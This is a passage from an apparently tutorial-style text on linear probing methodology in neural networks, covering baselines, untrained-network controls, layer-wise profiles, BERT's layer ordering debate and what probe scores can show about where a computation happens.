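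A probe might score well by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation occurs, because earlier positions recover the answer more often. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. First, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label, and the probes reached an average AUC of 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. Second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate, and the averages were 0.55 and 0.53. All 50 real probes at the layers they focused on beat the second control.

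Position therefore explains only a small part of the real scores. The probes could still use other cues, such as whether the current token states the answer, or whether the question is of an easy type for which the activations usually recover the answer.

### Regression on the raw inputs

Sometimes the target is already linearly decodable from the network's input. To test for this, researchers train the probe on the input itself, such as the pixel values of an image or the two operands of a sum. In the four-layer adder this baseline scores 1, so a perfect score at a later layer is no evidence that the network has added the operands. The baseline scores 0 in the network that multiplies two signs, so linear decodability from the input can't explain a score of 1 at a later layer.

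Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran the comparison on four sets of computer-generated images. One of them, SVG-World, shows four people and two animals, and the probes had to predict the objects' positions. In the other three, the targets were properties such as position, size and colour. The network was DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The scores are R²:

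| Images | Pixels at 32 × 32 | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

A probe on shrunken images scored higher than a probe on the trained network on three of the four datasets. The pixel probe had an advantage, with 3,072 inputs to the network probe's 768, but an R² of 0.91 is still weak evidence about DINOv3 when the pixels give 0.995. MPI3D was the only dataset where the targets were easier to decode from the network than from the pixels.

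The baseline's score depends on how the researcher encodes the input. For an addition problem, the operands could be supplied as two numbers, as separate digits, or as one indicator for each possible value. Digits suit a target such as "the units column produces a carry" better than whole numbers do, though no weighted sum of the digits equals that target exactly. It makes sense to report the score from the strongest simple encoding.

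### The embedding layer

A language model's input embeddings already contain a good deal of information from training. If a probe can predict the target from them, the later layers may only preserve that information. The baseline has to include every token the target depends on. In sums of the form "a + b =", the equals sign always has the same embedding, so a fairer baseline for a probe at that position would concatenate the embeddings of a and b.

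Barenholtz decoded historical figures' year of death from the embedding of the last token of their names, with an R² of 0.34 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.31 in Llama-2-7B. The average embedding of the whole name gave 0.52 in both models, and the best layers gave 0.70 in Pythia and 0.78 in Llama. In Pythia, the gain from the layers would therefore look almost twice as large with the last token as the baseline as with the whole name. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so even the whole-name baseline may be too low.

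Pimentel and colleagues proposed a more general version, which they call a control function. It reduces an activation to something less informative, such as the identity of the word. They fitted strong probes to both representations and measured how much uncertainty about the target each one left. The difference, or gain, is

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where T is the target, R the activation, c(R) the reduced version and H the remaining uncertainty. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For English parts of speech, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, out of 3.61 bits at the start. Across eleven languages, BERT did better than fastText in only five.

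In some languages the estimated gain was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because under their assumptions a BERT activation determines the word. But a probe with limited data may learn the word's tag more easily from fastText. They conclude that tagging words is not a very informative probing task. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the initial uncertainty.

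### The untrained network

A probe on a network's activations may score higher than a probe on its inputs even if the network has learned nothing. To test for this, researchers keep the architecture, draw new random weights, and fit the same probe at the same layers. They should repeat this with several sets of random weights.

Probes on untrained networks can score surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout a small image network for handwritten digits before training it. The random layers reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The convolution before it only computes weighted sums, which a linear probe can compute on its own.

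The product of two signs, a and b, shows how a random nonlinear step can help. Suppose an untrained layer adds one ReLU unit with the random weights 0.8 and 0.3:

u = max(0, 0.8a + 0.3b)

Checking the four possible inputs shows that u = 0.4 + 0.4a + 0.15b + 0.15ab. If the activations still contain a and b, as they can in a residual stream, a linear probe can therefore compute the product exactly:

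ab = (u − 0.4 − 0.4a − 0.15b) / 0.15

Almost any other pair of weights would work too. The best linear R² rises from 0 to 1 at this layer, although nobody has trained the network to multiply.

Attention can have a similar effect. In an untrained transformer it tends to spread fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, which brings a mixture of their vectors to the equals sign. Suppose a and b are numbers from 0 to 99, and each number is a single token with its own random embedding of 768 coordinates. A hundred random vectors of this length are linearly independent, so there is a weight vector whose dot product with the embedding of each number i is i. Its dot product with the mixture is a + b, up to a scale and a constant. In principle, a probe can therefore learn to predict sums from an untrained network, provided that every number occurs in the probe's training set. Holding out some of the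 numbers would reveal this, because the probe can't infer their values from random embeddings.

The strength of this baseline can depend on the probe's regularization penalty. Kutluozen and colleagues first used a fixed ridge penalty on SVG-World, and untrained DINOv3 scored 0.33. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, it scored 0.66, while the trained network rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The gap attributed to training therefore fell from 0.55 to 0.25. The activations of their untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the same fixed penalty shrank the weights of those probes much more.

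Researchers also have to choose how much of the network to randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and a probe on their otherwise untrained network scored within 0.3 points of one on ELMo's second layer at part-of-speech tagging. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and probe accuracy fell by at least half. Keeping the word vectors tests what the upper layers learned, while randomising everything tests what the whole model learned.

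Even if a probe scores no higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, the two networks may encode the target differently. In the ELMo comparison, control accuracy was about ten points lower on the second layer than on the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the second layer relied less on recognising words and more on grammatical information the network had learned.

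### Why enough random features are sufficient

Kutluozen and colleagues give a general reason for these results. Call each coordinate of an untrained layer a random feature, and suppose that the target is a weighted average over all the random features that the layer could have had. A layer with d features contains a random sample of them. The same weighted average over the sample estimates the target, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, as in an opinion poll. With probability at least 1 − δ, a linear probe with total squared error of at most ε exists once

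d ≥ k K² B² / (ε δ)

Here k is the number of targets, K limits the size of any feature, and B measures how complicated the targets are for this kind of feature. Smooth targets usually have a modest B, so almost any smooth target is linearly decodable from enough random features. The theorem shows that good weights exist, but finding them still takes enough examples. It also doesn't establish whether a layer with a few thousand coordinates is wide enough for a particular target.

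In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two numbers through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small ReLU network. When the network's weights were random, a probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. At that width, training the network to output the numbers did not improve the probe's accuracy.

### Three tests beyond decoding

To tell such networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. Reverse R² turns the probe around and predicts the activations h from the targets z:

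reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

E is the average over examples, and W and μ are the fitted weights and constants. The result is the share of the activations' variance that the targets explain linearly. If one of 100 coordinates equals the target and the other 99 have the same variance but are unrelated to it, the ordinary R² is 1 but the reverse R² is 0.01.

Spectral concentration uses only the largest principal components, as many as there are independent targets. It rescales them to equal variance and averages the fraction of each that the targets explain. The transfer test fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another, such as a different drawing style.

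At a width of 1,024, all the simulated networks had an ordinary R² of 1, but reverse R² was about 0.99 for a network trained with a strong weight penalty, 0.78 for one trained without it, and 0.2 for the random network. The other two tests distinguished wide networks less clearly. Spectral concentration in the random network rose from 0.31 at 64 units to 0.71 at 1,024, compared with almost 1 after training. The transfer test fitted the probe near the centre of the data and tested it farther out, and the random network's results approached those of the trained networks at large widths.

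SVG-World has an underwater and a Wild West version, so it also allows a transfer test. These are some of the results, with the trained network first and the untrained one second:

| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Correlation after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
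| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

All three tests separate trained from untrained DINOv3 more sharply than the ordinary score does. On transfer, CLIP hardly differs from its untrained version, and the untrained ResNet does better than the trained one. The transfer column uses correlations because activation scale differs between the two styles. Without a correction for this difference, the trained DINOv3 had a transfer R² of −58.8.

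A high reverse R² doesn't prove that training had any effect. On 3D Shapes, it was 0.67 for the untrained DINOv3 and 0.11 for the trained one. Each of those images shows one object against a plain background, so position, size and colour determine most of the pixels. Reverse R² was 0.84 for the raw pixels, so it is also high for a random network whose output stays close to its input.

A low reverse R² is just as easy to misread, because a language model's residual stream holds many things at once, and a sum that the next layer needs may account for very little of its variance. Among the three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had a higher ordinary R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their first two tests undervalue targets in low-variance directions or on curves. These tests measure how much of a layer a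 target takes up, not whether the network computes or uses it there.

### Simpler representations built from word statistics

A language model might reflect a property of the world only because certain words tend to appear together. Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors, which summarise which words each word appears near in a large body of text. He represented a name or a passage by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the words in context. In one set of vectors, those for places farther east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which shows how word co-occurrence can carry geographical information.

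He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes places or people with the same name. On the places and historical figures that have such a vector, the results were:

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
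| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates in R², as Barenholtz says, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends heavily on the worst predictions, so two sets of predictions can have similar R² and very different typical errors. The comparison also favours the article vectors in one respect, because each vector is already matched to the correct place, while a language model has to infer the place from its name.

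All these probes get much of their accuracy from coarse sorting. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe on the larger set of places that GloVe covers. Llama-2 therefore has some finer geographical information that GloVe lacks, but not much.

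Barenholtz also examined claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences, with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on the main test set. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and keyword counts reached 0.73. The word vectors did worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), a distinction all 25 models could make.

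For emotions, he used stories written without naming the emotion or its synonyms. Word vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Stories that avoid the word "grief" evidently still contain the vocabulary that goes with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the original claim, has no matching score because its stories were never released. Word vectors also can't explain the experiments in which changing these directions altered a model's behaviour.

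The article vectors suggest another explanation for why probe scores for coordinates rise across Pythia's layers. As a name passes through the layers, the model may identify the place and retrieve what it has learned about it. Latitude could then become decodable along with the country, its language and its neighbours, without any layer having to compute it. The baseline makes this explanation plausible but cannot confirm it, because similar scores don't show that Pythia stores the same associations as Wikipedia2Vec.

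## Drawing a layer-by-layer profile

A layer-wise profile plots probe scores against depth. Each point comes from a separate probe, so two layers' scores can differ because of how the researcher fitted the probes rather than because of anything in the network. Even with a carefully drawn curve, researchers still have to choose a layer from it, and the common ways of choosing can give different answers.

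### Making the layers comparable

The probes at every layer should use the same examples in the same split, each with its own penalty λ chosen from the same grid. Sharing the examples makes small differences between layers easier to detect. Suppose the probes at two layers are right on 90% and 91% of 2,000 test examples. If each layer had its own test examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 percentage points, so a one-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. With shared examples, only those on which the two probes disagree affect the difference. If there are 60 of these and the better probe is right on 40, the standard error is about 0.4 points, which makes the same gap stronger evidence.

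The number of coordinates can change with depth. Alain and Bengio took a random subset of 1,000 features from each layer of Inception v3. Some layers had 4,000 features and one had 426,320, so the subset was a quarter of some layers and about 0.2% of another. They acknowledged that there was no simple fair solution. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, but Li and Subramani found that some language models strongly compress their activations in the middle layers, so the activations vary along fewer directions there. It is therefore worth reporting both the width of each layer and the number of principal components that account for most of its variance.

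Intervals should reflect more than the choice of test examples. Repeating the fit with new random seeds shows how much the score depends on the probe's starting weights, but a ridge probe has only one solution, so a new seed changes nothing unless it also changes the split. Cross-validation folds vary the training data but share most of it, so an interval that treats them as independent tends to be too narrow. If the aim is to name a layer, the report should also give an interval for that layer. One way is to resample the test examples with replacement many times, find the layer again each time, and report the range.

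Baselines such as the untrained network and the control task can also change with depth, so each needs a full curve on the same plot. A baseline fitted to the raw inputs is a horizontal line.

Finally, each token position needs its own profile. Suppose that in the four-layer adder, a and b are independent with equal variance, and the vectors at their positions contain only their own values. A probe for the sum then scores 0.5 at each of those positions. At the equals sign, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 2. The average over the three positions would rise only from 0.33 to 0.67.

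### From a curve to a single layer

Here is an invented profile for a ten-layer network, where layer 0 is the input embedding:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gain | | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

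Four common summaries give four different answers:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest gain | layer 2 |
| Average depth, weighted by gain | 2.6 |
| First layer above 0.8 | layer 6 |
| Peak | layer 8 |

Each summary has a weakness. The threshold is arbitrary, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 moves the answer from layer 6 to layer 3. The peak is often hard to locate because curves tend to be flat near the top. With a standard error of 0.02, layers 7 and 9 could easily have scored higher than layer 8. The largest gain leaves out everything the other layers contribute.

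The weighted average multiplies each layer's number by its gain, adds up the results and divides by the total gain. When the curve falls at the end, the late losses count as negative weights and, oddly, pull the average towards the input. In this example, the first eight layers alone would give an average of 3.6 instead of 2.6.

### Measuring depth in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order as older language software, which often labelled parts of speech first, then analysed sentence structure, then meaning. They trained classifiers for eight such tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large and used two versions of average depth.

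Their first measure gives one probe access to all layers at once. The probe receives the mixture

h = γ × Σ sₗ hₗ

where hₗ is the activation at layer l, γ is a learned scale, and the weights sₗ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets these weights together with the rest of the probe. The "centre of gravity" is Σ l × sₗ, the average layer number under those weights.

The other measure uses a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δₗ is the improvement from adding layer l, the "expected layer" is

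Σ l × Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

with both sums starting at layer 1. Because each probe keeps access to the earlier layers, its score should not fall merely because a later layer discards something. In practice some scores still fell, and Tenney and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

Tenney and colleagues found the order they expected, with parts of speech earliest, followed by constituents (the phrases of a sentence), dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer BERT-base gave the same general order. But in BERT-large, the largest improvements for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They explain that many examples can be guessed early from shallow statistics, while the highest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layer that still improves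 the score.

An average also doesn't measure how spread out the weights are. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, and so does putting all the weight on layer 12. For two of the tasks that depend most on meaning, the weights were close to equal. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far each set of weights was from uniform.

The weights could also be partly arbitrary, since neighbouring layers contain similar vectors and a probe could shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) provides some evidence against this. In a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, the weights mostly formed smooth curves when plotted in layer order, although the probe had no information about that order. The paper also points out that the weights come only from the training data, so they don't show which layers matter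 on unseen examples.

### The dispute over the pipeline

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the claimed order statistically. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with a task's place in the pipeline (r = 0.93). The centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.32), and with eight tasks a correlation that small could easily arise by chance.

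Niu and colleagues also argue that the expected layer conflates how deep the improvements occur with how widely they are spread across layers. For all eight tasks, the largest improvement came in the first four layers, and for six it came in layer 1. A later expected layer therefore mostly reflects a longer tail of small improvements, and improvements were more evenly spread for tasks later in the pipeline (r = −0.87 between pipeline order and concentration). Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

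They also object that averaging layer numbers is a fallacy because the numbers are only ranks, like places in a race. This seems too strict. BERT's layers all have the same architecture, and a layer's number counts the processing steps so far. But the steps may not be equally important, so a difference of two layers can mean different things at different depths.

Niu and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah. That study had probed BERT-base one layer at a time and placed syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the top ones. All three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, but so did four of the five semantic tasks. For the tense of the main verb, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 percentage points.

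The GridLoc probe learns separate weights for layers and tokens in each sentence. In an experiment with 20 random seeds on the task of detecting two swapped words, the layer with the highest weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.2 layers for one seed and 0.8 for another. The token weights were much steadier. To decide whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, for instance, the probe concentrated its weight on the subject noun or its ending.

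The choice between peak and gain can even reverse the order of two tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, trained small nonlinear probes for parts of speech on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. They scored words with their most common tag separately from words with a rarer one, such as a word that is usually a verb but here serves as a noun. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

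| | Most common tag | Rarer tag |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Layer with the largest gain | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The rarer tags come later if we locate them by peak accuracy, but earlier if we locate them by largest gain. In the English model, accuracy on these tags peaked at layer 7, but the largest gain came at layer 1. The early gain makes sense because a word on its own suggests its usual tag, and the probe can first use the surrounding words at layer 1.

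Kunz and Kuhlmann also tried a gain that allows for forgetting. It compares a probe on both layers l − 1 and l to a probe on layer l − 1 alone, so layer l is not penalized for information it has lost. This hardly changed the pattern. The choice of model mattered far more, since the peak for rarer tags ranged from layer 4 to layer 11. Kunz and Kuhlmann averaged each probe's accuracy over ten seeds, but this cannot remove differences between the models.

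The evidence for a general order from syntax to semantics is therefore weaker than the 2019 results suggested, though interventions have since given that order some support. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that certain vectors in BERT, which it calls magnets, affect a syntactic task more than a semantic one when they are in early layers, and the semantic task more when they are in late layers. The experiment covers only BERT and a few English tasks. It also concerns the influence of particular vectors, so it doesn't settle which summary of a probe curve is best.

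### A steady rise and an unused half

Alain and Bengio found one of the most regular profiles in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their probes' error was 0.99 at the input, 0.88 after the third of the 16 blocks they listed, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 at the eighth block. The steady decline surprised them because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

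Part of the fall in error may come from later layers giving the probe more features. To limit the number of features, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to a single number. An image has three colour channels, so the input probe would have received three numbers, compared with 2,048 at the last block. Its error of 0.99 is therefore a poor measure of how well a linear probe could do with all the pixels. The largest single drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, also came where the number of channels doubled. But the number of features can't explain the whole curve. The error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks with 1,024 channels each, and it didn't fall at all when the number of channels doubled at the eighth block.

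They also built a network that was far too deep for its task, with 128 layers for recognising handwritten digits. To make it trainable, they added a connection that carried the input past the first half, and the network learned the task. They had wondered whether the first half would eventually become useful too, but the probes showed that it stayed unused. Its weights were not zero, but no useful signal passed through it, and the layers after the connection classified the digits. Neither the training loss nor the final accuracy would have revealed this.

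### Plateaus and peaks in language models

Profiles of language models often stop rising well before the final layer. In their survey, Lee and colleagues report that probe scores for times and places level off about halfway through the network. Scores for sentiment, such as whether a film review is positive, peak in the middle layers and then decline towards the output.

Bouwens found that probe accuracy dropped in the late layers of a newer model, Mistral-7B. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, he trained 128 linear probes across four instruction-tuned models to recognise which of 16 kinds of task a prompt contained. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning became decodable in earlier layers than some other categories. The finer differences are uncertain because there were only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. If a fifth of the prompts formed the test set,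 one prompt would change the accuracy by more than two percentage points.

Two targets can also have different profiles at the same token. Li and Subramani found that a word's inflection, such as its tense or number, was linearly decodable throughout the models they tested, while its dictionary form was prominent in early layers and became harder to decode in later ones.

### Timing an answer during written reasoning

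A language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), passes each new token through all its layers, so an answer could appear at different tokens as well as different layers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used linear probes to find out when the answer appears. They gave nine models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". After three worked examples, the models restated the equations, wrote "B=5", substituted it, and ended with "A=6".

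Each combination of layer, token position and variable had its own probe, trained to predict the variable's value, a single digit. Each probe had 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. No arithmetic expression appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2+3 makes 5. The problems also mixed addition with subtraction, which prevents a linear probe from calculating the exact result from separate copies of the digits and the operator. A linear probe could do this if every problem were an addition.

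They took the best accuracy over all layers at each position, and defined the time of an answer as the first position where that accuracy exceeded 90%. In all nine models, both A and B passed this threshold only after the written reasoning had begun. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy before that point was 17.9% for A and 50.5% for B, and both later reached 100%. B passed the threshold in the equation that states its value, and A in the final one. When a problem stated "B=2" directly, the probe could decode B perfectly from the question, so the low scores for calculated values don't mean that the probes fail on questions in general.

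Kudo and colleagues report the same pattern at other thresholds, but at 0.5 the time for B in Qwen2.5-7B would move back into the question. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy for B had already reached 67.4% during the question. Intermediate results therefore seem to be partly decodable before the models start writing, but the final answer does not.

By contrast, when a problem included an irrelevant equation such as "C=4+5", probe accuracy for C never exceeded 44%. When Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often predicted the right one at an earlier step.

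Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. Even the activations at "B=2+3" in the question, where probing partly succeeded, hardly influenced the later "B=5". However, the restated equations stayed in place, so the model could read "2+3" from its own reasoning. The result shows that the model did not depend on the earlier activations when a written copy was available.

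### Explanations that fit each shape

Most shapes have several possible causes, some in the network and some in the measurement:

| Shape | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Steady rise | Each layer does part of the calculation. An early layer finishes it and later ones gradually make the result linear. Different examples become decodable at different layers. Later layers have more coordinates, or more variance along the relevant directions. Random nonlinear steps help the probe even without training. |
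| Sudden jump | The layer computes the target. Attention delivers the ingredients and the probe combines them. The layer turns a nonlinear encoding into a linear one, or moves the target to a direction with more variance. |
| Early plateau | The input embeddings already contain the target. An early layer computes it and the residual stream carries it onwards. The score has reached its ceiling, so further changes cannot show. |
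| Middle peak | Later layers erase the target, encode it nonlinearly, or write so much else that a finite probe can no longer find it. The result has moved to another token position. The late layers represent the model's own answer, which differs from the target. |
| Below zero, then high | The early probes fit noise or have a poor penalty. The test examples differ from the training examples in a way that only affects the early layers. The later rise can have any of the causes of a jump. |

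A steady rise can hide sudden jumps because the profile averages over examples. If a different tenth of the examples becomes decodable at each of ten layers, the average rises in a straight line, although every example jumps at a single layer. The predicted label for an example can also change from one layer to another. For the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", Tenney and colleagues' classifiers for BERT-base first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the one being "smoked". Drawing separate curves for groups of examples, such as sums with and without a carry, can reveal some of what the average hides.

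## What a profile can and cannot prove about where the computation happens

One good argument for using a profile to locate a computation is that a linear probe can compute almost nothing itself. If a quantity is hard to compute from the input, but a probe at layer L predicts it on new inputs, the layers up to L must have done nearly all of the computation.

### The argument from hard targets

Suppose a network receives a number n that is the product of two large primes, and a probe at layer 20 predicts the remainder when the smaller prime, p, is divided by 3. The remainder of n is easy to compute but doesn't determine p's. If it is 1, the two primes have the same remainder, and if it is 2, they have different ones, so p's remainder could be 1 or 2 in either case. Finding it normally requires factoring n, which takes an enormous number of steps when the primes are large. The probe only computes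 a weighted sum, which can't factor n, so the first 20 layers must have done most of the factoring. They need not have computed the remainder itself, because the probe may be computing it from other information about p in those layers.

We can also make the argument by counting operations. A probe on d coordinates performs about 2d multiplications and additions. If computing the target takes at least K operations by any method, the layers up to L must perform at least K − 2d. For d = 4,096, the probe performs about 8,000 operations, while a single layer of Llama-3-8B performs more than 400 million per token.

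This only works if the target is hard to predict as accurately as the probe does. A probe that is right 75% of the time may be using an easy correlate of the target, even if the target is very hard to get right every time. The baselines therefore have to score lower than the probe, and the most important baseline is a probe on the raw inputs.

The test cases must also be new to both the network and the probe. If n and its factors appeared in the network's training data, the layers may retrieve the factors instead of computing them. If a language model has already written the factors in its reasoning, they are no longer hard to compute from the text.

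### A decision tree in a language model

*An experiment on hidden cognition* tried the argument on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt listed facts about a user and asked for a short explanation of some topic. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples taught the model to use the word "surprise" or a related word if the user met a condition:

- a man with a job had to have a doctoral degree;
- a man without a job had to be married;
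- a woman with a premium account had to have a secure connection;
- a woman without a premium account could be any age except 45.

Half of the examples met the condition. Before fine-tuning, the best linear probe predicted whether an example met it with 74% accuracy. After fine-tuning, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and probe accuracy first reached 100% at layer 13.

The experiment used the model before fine-tuning as its baseline, but one can also calculate how well the listed facts alone predict the condition. A simple rule is to predict that the condition holds whenever at least three of these five statements are true: the user is a woman, has a doctoral degree, is married, has a secure connection, and is not 45. With the frequencies used in the experiment, this rule is right 75% of the time. A probe could therefore reach the early score of 74% even if the network only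 represented the facts separately.

A score of 100% is different. Compare four men:

| Doctoral degree | Married | Employed | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |

Between them, the two men who meet the condition have the same facts as the two who don't. Any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total, so it cannot put both men in the first pair above a threshold and both in the second below it. It must therefore get at least one of the four wrong. The same is true of the women, and together these errors affect at least 7% of the examples. No weighted sum of the facts can exceed 93% accuracy, so the layers up to 13 must have combined the facts nonlinearly.

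That result is about computation and came from a probe without any intervention, but it is only an upper bound. The network may have evaluated the rule at layer 8 and kept the result in some other form until layer 13. It may also have evaluated the rule at an earlier token, since the probe was applied only to the first token of the reply.

### Targets that a probe can add up

For a sum, the argument fails completely, as in the four-layer adder. If a probe with weights u reads a from an activation h, and another with weights v reads b, then

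a + b = u · h + v · h = (u + v) · h

A probe that receives both numbers at layer 0 predicts their sum perfectly, even though the network has not added them yet and might never do so.

Some probe targets can be written as sums, such as the logarithm of a product ab, which equals log a + log b. Several language models represent the logarithms of numbers in an almost perfectly linear form, so a probe for the logarithm of a product could score well at a layer where no multiplication has taken place.

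Even the product itself is often mostly additive. Write a = μ + α and b = μ + β, where μ is the mean of both numbers and α and β are their independent deviations from it. Then

ab = μ² + μα + μβ + αβ

A linear probe can predict everything except αβ. If both numbers have variance σ², the best score is

R² = 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²)

For whole numbers from 1 to 99, μ is 50 and σ² is about 817, so the score is 0.86. The score was zero in the sign-multiplying network only because the signs had a mean of zero. A probe for products of whole numbers in this range has to score well above 0.86 to be evidence that any layer has multiplied them.

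Darade and Thorat found a milder version of this problem with the intermediate steps of digit extraction. Linear models could partly predict some of these quantities from the input numbers, and some could already be decoded from the transformer before training. The trained activations still gave better predictions than the inputs did, but only this difference can count towards the argument from hard targets.

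### A sum that changes form

A profile can also place a calculation too late. Suppose a five-layer network adds hours on a clock: given a and b, each from 0 to 11, it has to find the remainder of a + b on division by 12. Layer 1 brings both numbers to the last position as angles, A = 150° × a and B = 150° × b, each stored as a cosine and a sine. This is the circle with N = 12 and k = 5. Layer 2 adds the angles using

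cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Adding 12 to the sum turns the angle through five full circles, so the angle depends only on the sum's remainder after division by 12. Layers 3 and 4 don't change the angle, and layer 5 converts it into a number along one direction.

If all pairs of hours are equally common, the best linear probes score as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
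|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for the plain number | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 |
| R² for its cosine and sine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network did the addition at layer 2, where the score in the first row barely moves. Most people would place it at layer 5 from that row, because the score jumps there. The jump does show that the sum exists by layer 5, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the low scores at earlier layers that the sum did not exist yet.

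The example resembles real cases. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) recounts that transformers that learn this kind of arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. A researcher who tried cosines and sines would find the right layer, but nothing in the first row suggests trying them.

### Plateaus and by-products

A high probe score at layer 20 may mean only that the residual stream has carried the quantity there from an earlier layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) gives this as a reason a feature can remain readable even if nothing later uses it. Okamoto and Sarti probed Llama-3.3-70B as it played one of two people planning a research project. Its instructions described the level of expertise to portray, and probe accuracy for this level stayed above 0.60 at every sampled layer, compared with 0.25 for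 guessing.

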